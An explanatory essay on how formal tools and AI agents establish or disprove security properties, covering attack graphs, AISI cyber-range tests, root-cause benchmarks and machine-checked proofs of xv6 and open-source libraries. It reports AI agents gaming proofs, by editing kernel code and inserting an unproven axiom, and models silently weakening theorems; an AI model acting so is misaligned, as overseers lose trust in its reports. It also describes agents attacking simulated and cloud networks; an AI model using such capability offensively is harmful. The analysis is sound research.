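Suppose a policy lets every account whose name begins with `acme-` read the database's backups. The company owns three such accounts and wrote the rule for them, but anybody can register a fourth. When the solver checks whether an outsider can read the backups, it returns a request from an account with an invented name. If the company lists its three accounts instead, the solver can prove that the policy allows no requests from outsiders. This kind of analysis is routine; Amazon's engineers reported in 2022 that they were making a billion solver queries a day. The proof doesn't rule out access by a thief who has an employee's password, because the formula doesn't distinguish the thief from the employee.

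### Chains of flaws

A company can pass all these checks and still lose its data, because an attacker may take over a machine that is allowed to use the database. Attack graphs represent the chains of steps that lead to such a breach. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes a tool that combines facts about a network with general rules about what an attacker can do next. This simplified version has two rules. A machine is "flawed" if it has a known vulnerability that gives control to anyone who can connect to it.

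```text
rules
 1  controls(B) if controls(A), connects(A, B), flawed(B)
 2  reads(D)    if controls(A), connects(A, D), has_login(A, D)

facts
 3  controls(internet)
 4  connects(internet, web)       flawed(web)
 5  connects(web, reports)        flawed(reports)
 6  connects(reports, database)   has_login(reports, database)
```

The attacker starts outside and can control the web server by rule 1 and line 4. Rule 1 and line 5 then give the attacker control of the reports server, and rule 2 and line 6 give access to the database. The database has no flaw and accepts no connections from the internet, so header space analysis would correctly find that no outside packet reaches it.

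Removing any one fact on lines 4 to 6 breaks this chain. If there were a second reports server with the same flaw and login, repairing only one of them would leave the database readable, for the same reason that deleting line 7 of the file server would not have stopped the leak.

Under the rules, an attacker never loses anything already gained, which makes the calculation fast. For 100 machines, the tool has to compute only 100 facts, each stating whether the attacker can control a particular machine. A model checker that considers every combination of controlled machines has to handle 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and an earlier attack-graph tool built on model checking had this problem on networks of moderate size. Ou and colleagues report that MulVAL takes seconds on networks with thousands of machines, once it has the input facts. On a real network with hundreds of users, it found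 a violation caused by software vulnerabilities, and the administrators fixed it.

It could reason about 84% of the Red Hat Linux bugs in a public database of known flaws. Unreported flaws aren't in that database, but an analyst can add a hypothetical flaw, such as one in the network's own database, and see what it would allow. This matters more now that AI agents find new flaws in large numbers. If an attacker has such an agent, it may be prudent to mark every complicated program as flawed, which leaves only the connections and logins as protection.

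| Method | What it can rule out | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header space analysis | Packets that get from one point to another | Forwarding rules of every device | Later changes, flaws inside devices |
| Batfish | The same, for routes it has calculated | Configuration files and a chosen situation | Situations nobody chose, flaws inside devices |
| Minesweeper | Stable routes that break a property | Configuration files and the property | Periods of change, flaws inside devices |
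| Zelkova | Requests that a policy wrongly allows | Policies and a definition of "outsider" | Stolen passwords, flaws in the service |
| MulVAL | Chains of listed flaws and permissions | A list of machines, connections, logins and flaws | Unknown flaws, machines missing from the list |

People are mostly absent from these models. An analyst can add a rule that some employee will open a malicious attachment, but can't calculate which employee will do it or what else that person might be persuaded to do. Lists of machines also go out of date. If someone sets up a test server and forgets to list it, MulVAL will draw a graph that is correct for the listed machines but leaves out the server.

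### Agents inside simulated networks

An attacking agent starts out knowing few or none of the machines on a network and has to find them, their connections and their flaws during the attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how far agents get in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours.

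*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's later results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* covers a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart. The last three rows of the table give the results AISI announced in December 2026 for a harder range, Zero Energy.

| Model | Range | Attempts that reached the end |
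|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 (16 steps on average) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3, which anyone can download | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
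| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Progress was already quick before Mythos Preview. AISI found that, with a budget of 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, a model from August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Larger budgets also helped. The attempts in the first two rows of the table had up to 100 million tokens each.

The Last Ones is an easy target in several ways. AISI gives the agent its first foothold, and AISI's experts have placed vulnerabilities in the network so that they form a chain. The range has no active defenders, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. An agent that finishes has shown that it can find and follow a long route, but it hasn't had to discover whether one exists.

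Zero Energy is a cyber range with no planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network in three separately administered sections with automated protection on its machines. AISI built it with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models had to gain administrative control of the research section. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do this. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI says that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and combined what they had learned about different systems, and that it had not seen models do any of this on its earlier ranges.

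This is better evidence for analysis across a whole network than anything from The Last Ones, but an error in the range's router weakens it. The error let the models make their connections appear to come from inside, so they could reach protected services without first taking over the outer machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's acknowledgement that the models in effect began with the network already partly compromised. The experts who built and reviewed the network missed the error, but header space analysis would probably have exposed it before the test, because it starts from every possible header, including those with a false sender.

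No person or AI responded to alarms on Zero Energy either. AISI had removed the models' safeguards and turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

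Other tests suggest that defences help. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular found that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. This seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result, though the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". The model scored 52% on tasks that required evading detection, about the same as its predecessor. In an experiment described in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI defenders inside the simulated network significantly reduced the attackers' success.

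### A real cloud system

The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* cautions that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use. AISI has also tested models on a copy of its research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud and has the same defences. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that the agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

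One model found a way to do this by combining five independent steps, for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought routine review would probably have missed it. Nobody had planted the flaw, which depended on how permissions and isolation worked together across the platform. This is among the clearest published examples of an agent finding the kind of interaction that motivates global causal analysis.

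The agents that probed the running system did better than those that only read its source code. The agents that only read the code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of these flaws were harmless in practice. Some were deliberate compromises, and others were already prevented by a different part of the code. Reading the code was the easiest method to set up, but it took the most human effort because senior engineers had to spend so much time checking the reports. A basic commercial alarm system detected none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain other users' credentials.

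### Finding the cause of a failure

In tests of root-cause analysis, an agent has to identify the fault that first caused a system to fail, rather than break into the system. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) points out that one failure can cascade through many components. Suppose customers of an online shop can't pay because the product catalogue ran out of memory, which led to errors in the payment, cart and delivery services. If delivery recorded the most errors, an agent that only counted error messages would wrongly blame delivery.

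OpenRCA, an early benchmark, has 335 real failures and 68 gigabytes of records from the systems involved. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model initially solved only about 11% of the cases. ITBench, which Saurabh Jha and colleagues published in 2025, tests agents on faults in running systems, and the best agents initially resolved fewer than one in seven of its reliability problems. Both results come from models that are now old.

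Scores are much higher on *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) than on OpenRCA. It has 754 cases and 57 types of fault in two applications, an online shop and a railway ticket system. The best of eleven models scored 0.78 out of 1 on the shop and 0.68 on the ticket system. The difference doesn't measure progress, because the two benchmarks use different faults, records and scoring.

The most clearly documented error is stopping too early. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on the shop and 29.4% on the ticket system. Hu and colleagues found a similar problem in code audits, where models reached correct verdicts through faulty reasoning. An agent might blame the catalogue because catalogues often run out of memory, without checking whether this one did so before the other services failed. An operator who restarts the catalogue on that basis loses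 time whenever the guess is wrong.

Cloud-OpsBench tests only part of causal analysis, because it records each failure as a snapshot. An agent can examine the snapshot with ordinary diagnostic tools and look for signs of a cause, but it can't repair one component and see whether the failure stops, which is the most direct way to check a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The newer *SRE-Marathon* (2026) instead tests agents continuously as a system changes, and *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) uses engineers' reports of real incidents in five large cloud systems.

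Success on one benchmark may not carry over to other systems. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026) examines diagnosis guided by a graph of the system and concludes that its result is tied to a single benchmark.

### Can an outsider reach this database?

Suppose the company in the attack-graph example uses both kinds of analyser to answer this question. Header space analysis shows that no packet from the internet reaches the database, and Zelkova might show that the access policy allows no outsider's request. Both results are correct, but they miss the route through the reports server. MulVAL finds that route if the server and its flaw are on its list, but misses it if an employee set up the server last month and told nobody.

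An agent could discover the server by exploring the network, and might find a flaw in it that no vulnerability database lists. If the agent then reads a record from the company's database, the company knows that an attacker could read its data.

If the agent fails, the company learns much less. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, and anyone who had relied on it would have thought the network safe. GPT-6 Astra then got in on every run it completed. Repeating the test with the same model helps only if the model has a reasonable chance of success each time. An agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, and one that lacks a necessary skill will fail however often it tries.

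The network tools can rule out an outcome definitively because they cover every packet or request in their models. For the company's question, a "no" depends on the web server, the reports server and the firewall all running software that does only what the model allows, and establishing that requires proofs about the programs themselves.

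## What a machine-checked proof guarantees about a whole system

Most machine-checked proofs about programs cover one algorithm or one component, but researchers have also produced a few for complete compilers and operating-system kernels.

### A compiler and a small kernel

A compiler translates source code into machine code, and an error in it can put a flaw into a correct program. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a compiler for C, together with a proof in Rocq that it translates correctly. Suppose CompCert turns a source program S into machine code M, and no run of S does anything that the C standard leaves undefined. The theorem is then

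behaviours(M) ⊆ behaviours(S)

where a behaviour is a sequence of inputs and outputs, together with whether the program stops. The compiled program can do only what the source program allows.

CompCert adds no flaws when it compiles a program, but it doesn't remove flaws already in the source. Its theorem covers only programs without undefined behaviour. The faulty `put` writes outside its table when the key is 7041 and the position is 16, which is undefined behaviour, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a program that makes this call.

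In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on randomly generated programs. They found wrong translations in every compiler except the version of CompCert then in development, which they tested for about six years of processor time. The errors they had reported in earlier versions of CompCert were outside the scope of its proof.

The seL4 kernel controls a machine's hardware and keeps its programs apart. Its theorem has the same form as CompCert's. The proof guarantees that the kernel's C code behaves only in ways allowed by an abstract specification of each kernel operation, so the kernel never writes outside a table or follows a null pointer. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, compared with 3 person-years and 42,000 lines for CompCert.

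The seL4 team designed the kernel with the proof in mind. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) write in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that the verified version runs on only one processor core and responds to device interrupts at only a few points in the code, and that the proof excludes devices that write to memory by themselves, as disk controllers normally do.

### An ordinary kernel, down to the machine code

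Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a small Unix-like system that MIT uses for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and was not designed for verification. The proof covers the 8,725 machine instructions the compiler produced, so a compiler error would have made the proof fail.

Those instructions run on a mathematical model of a computer with eight cores based on RISC-V, an open processor design. The model includes shared memory, interrupts, a disk controller that writes to memory, and power failures that can happen partway through an instruction. The main theorem is that if the machine starts with this kernel and this disk image, every run of the model preserves the kernel's invariants. User programs therefore can't corrupt the kernel's memory, and the file system stays consistent after any power cut.

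The researchers then proved a theorem about what a user sees on the console:

| Situation | What may appear |
|---|---|
| The user types `echo hello world` | `hello world`, one of a few error messages, or nothing |
| The user runs an unverified program in xv6's sandbox | Anything until the next restart, then normal output |
| The user overwrites the command shell with `echo xx > /sh` | Anything, even after a restart, though the kernel's invariants still hold |

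"Nothing" is in the first row because the theorem restricts what the system may output but doesn't require any output. Even a kernel that froze immediately would satisfy the theorem. The researchers ruled that out by running xv6 and typing the command.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold in the real system. For xv6, this includes the processor model from the standards body RISC-V International, the program that translates that model into Rocq, and the researchers' own models of memory, devices and power. It also includes the script that copies the kernel binary into Rocq, and Rocq's proof checker. The compiler and the kernel's source code are not in the trusted base. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* argues that users of fully verified software need to trust only the specification and the checker. The list for xv6 is longer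 because its theorem is about a physical machine, so the models of that machine must also be correct.

The work took two researchers 102 days and less than $3,000 in subscriptions to Claude, plus rented computers. Apart from files that tools generated automatically, AI agents wrote all the Rocq code, about 1.27 million lines. The researchers designed the overall method, chose many of the abstractions, and typed 6,058 instructions with a median length of 13 words. They did not have to read the proofs, because Rocq checks them.

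About 725,000 of those lines concern the kernel itself. That is 109 lines of proof for each line of kernel code, compared with 19 to 23 for seL4, depending on which count one uses. The ratio is higher partly because the proof follows every machine instruction and the agents often spelled out steps a human would leave to automation. The theorem applies only to this exact binary, so the agents had to repair the proof each of the 26 times the researchers updated the kernel during the project.

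### How proofs of parts join

The proof is too large for anyone to write as a single argument, so the agents proved separately that each kernel function meets its specification if the functions it calls meet theirs. A short linking file then supplies the proofs of the called functions. The links eventually reach the code that runs at power-on, and by then no assumptions about other functions remain unproved.

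In the proxy example, joining the two programs would go like this. The proxy guarantees that a forwarded path p doesn't contain `..`. To keep outsiders inside `/srv/public`, the file server needs decode(p) not to contain `..`. To join the proofs, somebody has to show that

if p does not contain `..`, then decode(p) does not contain `..`

This is false for `/%2e%2e/secret.txt`, so the proof can't be finished. The failed proof reveals the mismatch even if neither team has heard of double encoding, but only if somebody tries to prove the rule about `/srv/public`.

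Programs can also interfere with each other without exchanging any messages, by using the same memory. The xv6 proof handles this with concurrent separation logic, an extension of the logic that Infer uses. Each piece of changeable memory has one owner at a time, and a proof about some code may read or write only what that code owns. Consider a counter that several cores share:

```c
 1  acquire(&lock);
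 2  count = count + 1;
 3  release(&lock);
```

Line 2 may compile to three instructions, which load the number, add one, and store the result. If two cores run them at the same time, both may load 5 and store 6, and the counter misses an increase. The lock prevents this. In a simplified form, its invariant is

lock ↦ v ∗ ((v = 0 ∗ P) ∨ v = 1)

Here v is 0 when the lock is free and 1 when some core holds it, and P is ownership of whatever the lock protects, in this case `count`. While the lock is free, P belongs to the lock. The function `acquire` passes P to its caller, and `release` requires the caller to give it back. On line 2 the code owns `count`, so the proof can treat the counter as private. The proof doesn't have to consider how the cores' steps could interleave, because any other code that touches `count` must obtain ownership first.

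The same rule exposed a bug in xv6. The serial port that carries console text has a short queue for outgoing characters. One part of the kernel added output from user programs to the queue, and another added the kernel's own messages. Each checked that there was room and then added a character. If both checked when only one place was free, both would write and the queue would overflow. Each part had a valid proof that relied on that part owning the queue. The theorem about the whole system requires every resource to be assigned at the start, and the same queue couldn't be assigned twice.

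Neither part calls the other, and the flaw appears only when they run together. Nobody had to guess that they should be compared, because the final theorem couldn't be proved until all ownership claims were consistent.

A failed proof doesn't show where the error is, or even that there is one. The agents got stuck on a function that creates records for new files. In one attempt they changed the kernel's code to make the proof easier, and in another they added the missing fact as an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The researchers caught both. The error was in a different function, which marked a deleted file's record as free while still using it, so another process could claim the record too early.

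In another case, the code was correct for a reason that was hard to see. A malicious program file could not crash the kernel by requesting memory all the way up to a reserved address, because the machine would run out of physical memory long before reaching it. The proof succeeded once it included this fact about the machine as a whole.

The project found ten bugs in the kernel, one in a user program, one in the official processor model, and one in a tool that translates the model.

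### Ruling out attacks nobody has thought of

A defender might worry that a specification has to list every kind of attack. People who work on formal methods have an answer for one of the worst kinds, in which an attacker makes a system run code of the attacker's choice. Take an internet service that adds positive numbers, with the specification that it only ever outputs positive numbers. The argument runs as follows:

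1. By the proof, the service outputs only positive numbers in every run, whatever anyone sends it.
2. Suppose some message let an attacker run any code on the service.
3. The attacker could then send code that outputs 0.
4. The service would have a run in which it outputs 0, which contradicts the proof.
5. So no such message exists.

The specification only has to forbid one thing the attacker's code could make the system do. It doesn't mention buffers, pointers or injected code. A proof from 1995 would have ruled out taking over the service with a format-string attack, years before those attacks became widely known.

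The argument is valid, but it assumes the attacker can do anything at all. A weak specification can rule out a complete takeover and still permit smaller manipulations. Suppose a stray write like the one in `put` could change one digit of a stored sum, so that the service outputs 5 for 2 + 2. The output is still positive, so the proof doesn't exclude this. A proof of the stronger specification that the service outputs the correct sum would exclude it.

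Many attacks also need no injected code. The doubly encoded request makes the file server run its own code exactly as written. A proof that the server returns the file at the decoded path would rule out injection but still allow the leak. Attackers can likewise exploit missing permission checks, which were common among the flaws NOVA reported, without injecting code.

An operating system runs code that other people wrote, so its specification has to define what that code may affect. The xv6 proof allows a user program to contain any instructions. It shows that after each instruction, either the program is still confined to its own memory or control has passed to the kernel at the proper entry point. An attacker may be able to inject code into an unverified program running on xv6, but can't use that program to take over the kernel, as long as the machine behaves like the proof's model of it.

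### Leaks through timing

A specification that covers only a program's replies does not constrain how long they take. Suppose a server compares a submitted password with the stored password one character at a time and stops at the first difference. The server meets its specification, which is to reply "yes" to the right password and "no" to all others. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first character is right. An attacker who can measure this difference can find the characters one at a time. For eight characters from an alphabet of 64, that takes at most 8 × 64 = 512 guesses, provided the measurements are accurate. Without the timing, the attacker could need up to 64⁸ guesses, or about 281 trillion.

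The proof remains correct throughout this attack, which involves no injected code. To exclude the attack, the specification must require that an observer sees the same thing whatever the secret is. Checking this means comparing two runs that differ only in the secret, because looking at each run separately isn't enough. The model must also include everything the observer can measure. Kaashoek and Zeldovich state that their theorems don't cover leaks of data from one process to another. seL4's researchers later proved that their kernel can prevent many such leaks, but not those that work through timing.

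### When the machine differs from the model

A proof applies to a physical computer only if the computer does nothing that the proof's model rules out. Repeatedly reading the same rows of some memory chips can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. In 2015, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien used it to take control of a computer's kernel. Ordinary models of memory don't include such flips, so a theorem about one of these models could be true even if an attacker took over the machine.

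One remedy is to put the fault into the model, as Dullien did with the single flipped bit in his password server. But a proof like his covers only the faults that somebody thought to include. The injection argument removes the need to list attacks on the software, but someone still has to list the hardware faults.

Researchers can also compare the model with real machines. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small test programs on an emulator, a simulated processor design and, where possible, a physical RISC-V board. They found 35 discrepancies. For example, their model disk carried out requests in the order it received them, but the emulator's disk sometimes reordered them. The researchers changed the model to allow any order and repaired the proof. A model is unsafe only if it omits something the machine can do, because a theorem that covers extra behaviours still covers the real ones.

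The tests also showed that the board's processor can keep old copies of instructions after the memory has changed. xv6 lacked the instruction that clears these copies, so a new program could have run leftover code from an earlier one. The first published version of the proof, in September 2026, used a model that left out this effect, so no proof based on that model could have exposed the bug. The researchers found the bug when a proof failed after they made the model more realistic.

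A model can also be more accurate than the usual test machine. The kernel's developers had tested xv6 only on the emulator, which starts in a different memory-management mode from the one the RISC-V standard specifies. The proof was based on the standard and showed that xv6 would fail on hardware that follows it.

### When the specification is wrong or too costly

A theorem can also be true without meaning what its readers think it means. Late in the xv6 project, the researchers asked an agent whether all the work was finished, expecting it to say yes. The agent pointed out that the theorem about power cuts was empty because it assumed that the machine started each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so a crash could never damage anything. One of the design documents already mentioned this in a long list of details that the researchers had not read in full.

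*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that language models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, and a proof checker can't catch this. Using the theorem in a later proof gives some protection, because a specification that is too weak usually won't support that proof. This worked for the specifications of individual functions in the xv6 project, so the researchers could check them less carefully. No later proof uses the final theorem, so people have to read it.

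For the console theorem, this means about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus the official processor model. About 1,600 of those lines describe the result itself, mainly what a few commands may print. That is much less than 1.27 million lines of proof, but about a quarter of the length of the kernel.

Critics of this approach object that specifying a realistic system would take a colossal effort. One reply is that a partial specification is still useful, since the injection argument needs only one forbidden behaviour. Writing specifications also reveals errors before anyone attempts a proof. For example, xv6 has an operation that stops the process with a given number. When the researchers specified its behaviour for the number 0, they noticed that it marked an unused slot, so the process later assigned to that slot would die as soon as it started. A proof of the kernel's invariants alone would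 have missed this error, because it broke none of them.

The objection is much stronger for business software than for kernels. People have decades of experience describing what a file system should do, but the rules for who is allowed to see which invoice at a particular company may exist only in the heads of several employees, who may disagree. A proof can show only that the software follows the rules they write down.

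### Two views of provably safe software

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 building powerful AI, and the software and hardware around it, so that they provably meet stated requirements. Their case for software relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. An AI could write a program and its proof, and a small checker that people understand would accept them only if the proof was valid. People wouldn't need to trust the AI, and an attacker's intelligence wouldn't matter because no attacker can make a true theorem false.

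Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on generated inputs, is more doubtful in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He sees a substantial difficulty in each of three gaps: between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. In his view, proving that a system is safe according to a model of the world still leaves someone to show that the model matches the world.

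His strongest criticisms concern proofs about neural networks and biology. For ordinary software, he broadly supports using AI to build verified tools, though not as a substitute for other AI safety work. The two sides are therefore closer on this subject than the title of his talk suggests.

The xv6 proof supports Tegmark and Omohundro's view that this can be done. AI agents wrote the proof, and a checker accepted it, without any person reading it in full. The discrepancies between the model and the test machines support Hatfield-Dodds, but also show that the gap can be manageable when the model represents a processor with a published description. His objection is stronger when a specification depends on people. A proof can establish that a database answers only requests with a valid password, but not that the person who typed the password was entitled to it.

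Scale is another limit. The Linux kernel has about 26 million lines of code, almost 4,000 times as many as xv6. At 109 lines of proof per line of code, a similar proof for Linux would need about 2.8 billion lines. Linux is also more complex than xv6, which was written for teaching.

Verifying everything may not be necessary. A small verified kernel can confine large unverified programs. Engineers have used the seL4 kernel this way on an autonomous helicopter, to prevent untrusted components from interfering with critical ones. The company could confine its reports server the same way. An attacker who took over the server could not then reach the rest of the machine, but could still read the database, because the server needs a database login to do its job.

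## AI used together with verification tools

AI agents wrote nearly all of the xv6 proof, and the two researchers didn't have to trust them because Rocq checked every step. In this method, called generate-and-check, a language model proposes something that is hard to find but easy to test, and a separate tool accepts or rejects it. The proposal may be a proof, an invariant, or an input that should crash a program. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs and makes the model try again.

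### One invariant, two guesses

This loop copies a text into `buf`, a 16-slot array, leaving out the spaces. Earlier code ensures that `len`, the length of the text, is at most 16.

```c
 1  i = 0;
 2  n = 0;
 3  while (i < len) {
 4      if (src[i] != ' ') {
 5          buf[n] = src[i];
 6          n = n + 1;
 7      }
 8      i = i + 1;
 9  }
```

The goal is to prove that `n` is below 16 whenever line 5 runs. The model has to propose an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true on every pass. The invariant and the loop condition, `i < len`, must together imply that `n` is below 16 at line 5.

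Suppose the model proposes `n ≤ 16`. This is true at the start, when `n` is 0. An SMT solver then looks for a state where the guess holds but the loop would make it false or write outside the table. It returns `i = 3`, `len = 10`, `n = 16`, and a letter as the next character. In this state, line 5 writes outside the table, so the checker rejects the guess. The guess allows this state even though no real run reaches it, since a program that has read three characters can't have copied 16.

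The counterexample shows that a connection between `n` and `i` is missing, so the model now proposes `n ≤ i`. Both start at 0. Each pass adds 1 to `i` and at most 1 to `n`, so the statement stays true. When line 5 runs, `n ≤ i < len ≤ 16`, so `n` is below 16. The solver finds no counterexample this time, and the checker accepts the invariant.

The model may have reasoned its way to `n ≤ i` or copied it from a similar loop in its training data, but the result is the same. Flawed reasoning behind a correct verdict, which Hu and colleagues often found in code audits, does no harm when a checker tests the proposal itself. The model can also propose relations that simpler analysers can't express. An interval analysis, for example, would raise a false alarm on this loop because it can't express `n ≤ i`.

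*Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (Kamath, 2024) calls the method guess-and-check and applies it with general-purpose models of GPT-4's generation. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes a tool that uses a model to add invariants and other hints to Dafny programs, because most developers have never learned the logic needed to write these hints.

The method catches invalid proofs, but it doesn't check whether the goal is right. If the model can also edit the goal, it can change "`n` is below 16" to "`n` is below 17" and give a valid proof of the weaker claim, even though the table has only 16 slots and an index of 16 would be out of bounds. Someone other than the model has to set the goal or at least read it.

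### From fuzz tests to proofs

For existing software, verification goals can come from the harnesses that people wrote for fuzzing. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used these harnesses in a project they published in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All the libraries were in Google's OSS-Fuzz, so each already had at least one harness.

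*Pre-QED* (2026) describes how the pipeline compiles the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V processors. The specification covers what this program does on every input. Claude then writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs.

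The project produced proofs for 239 harnesses. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they total about 180 million lines of Rocq, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. That is 33 lines of proof per instruction, compared with about 83 for the xv6 kernel. The kernel proof also had to deal with several cores, interrupts and power cuts, which probably explains much of the difference.

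A proof attempt on a faulty program can't succeed, and the attempts exposed hundreds of bugs. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library that reads XML files. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists others:

- a counter that drops below zero during decompression and can cause an out-of-bounds write
- an image decoder that fails only on about 64 MB of input, with more than 2 GB of memory in use
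- an out-of-bounds read that depends on the order of operations on open files
- a logic error that bypasses a restriction on loading files

Fuzzers seldom try inputs of tens of megabytes because each run takes so long. A proof can cover large inputs as easily as small ones if the invariant covers both. Claude also fixed bugs and wrote new proofs for the fixed programs.

Cost still seems to matter. РБК-Украина reports that Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to make verifying critical components much cheaper. Each proof is specific to one compiled program. It covers single-threaded code that is statically linked (everything the program needs is in one file) and runs on RISC-V in a model of Linux. Most people run these libraries on other processors, often from separate files that several programs share. A bug in the source code will usually affect these users too, but the guarantee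 doesn't automatically carry over to them because their computers run different instructions.

*Pre-QED* raises a more basic problem. A proof based on a fuzz harness covers only one way of using the library. Suppose the harness for `put` takes the position and the character from the input but always passes 0 as the key. Line 7 of `put` then sets the position to 0 every time. Claude could prove that this program never fails on any input, and Rocq would accept the proof, but `put` would still write outside its table when called with the key 7041.

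The paper's remedy is a verification harness, which models all legal uses of a library. For `put`, the harness would allow any key, position and character, so the proof would fail. For a larger library, it would also call the functions in any permitted order. *Pre-QED* includes such harnesses for 29 libraries, published as open challenges. Someone still has to decide which uses are legal. If the manual for `put` tells callers to keep the position below 16, `put` is correct and any bug is in a caller.

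### Thirteen million lines for one theorem

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the best-known demonstration of how much proof an AI can now write. The theorem is about the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. If n is a whole number above 2, the equation has no solution in which a, b and c are all whole numbers above zero. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected that converting it into a form a computer could check would take years. Anthropic reports that Claude did this in 11 days, working largely on its own, and that it wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project with the same aim at Imperial College London, said that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

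An earlier attempt with several agents had stalled because they lost track of the project's state. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* attributes the later success to a platform that keeps a shared graph of which theorems depend on which. An agent could then use a theorem without reading its proof, much as the xv6 agents used the specifications of functions they hadn't verified themselves. Claude also built on Lean's mathematics library and adapted some files from Buzzard's project.

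Thirteen million lines in 11 days is nearly 14 lines a second. At that rate, the 2.8 billion lines estimated earlier for a proof of Linux would take about six and a half years, or less if several such efforts ran at once. A proof of Linux would pose problems that a proof of Fermat's theorem doesn't, so this is not a forecast. But the length of the proof alone no longer looks like a decisive obstacle.

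Deciding what to prove is much harder for software than for mathematics. Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, and a tool confirmed that the statement Claude proved matches the one in Lean's library. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that mathematics has had settled rules for centuries, whereas somebody must first define how an application should behave. Even then, its designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

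Mathematicians also already knew that Fermat's theorem was true, and Claude could follow Wiles's argument. With a real program, the statement to be proved is often false at first, so much of the work is finding out why, changing the program, and starting again.

In some cases, though, the specification takes almost no work to write. If an AI translates a program into another language, the new version has to behave like the old one, and a tool can generate that requirement from the old code. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes such a tool for translations from Rocq to Lean, and argues that as software grows, many new features consist largely of transforming existing ones without changing what they do. Published standards also make the specification easier to write. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code follows the standard for that format.

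### Scores on proof benchmarks

Benchmarks for program verification usually supply the specification, so they measure only the work that comes after it. In one benchmark of small Dafny programs, the model fills in missing hints until the verifier accepts the program. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues reported in September 2025 that the best score on this benchmark had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. In their own benchmark, the model receives a specification and has to write both the program and the proof. Models from 2025 succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and 27% in Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof itself.

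More recent scores are higher and come from real projects. *RAIN* (2026) presents an agent specialised in Rocq that completes over 90% of the proofs in Parcas, a repository that appeared after the agent's underlying model was released, so the model can't have learned those proofs in training. The agent also costs considerably less to run than Claude Code and Codex.

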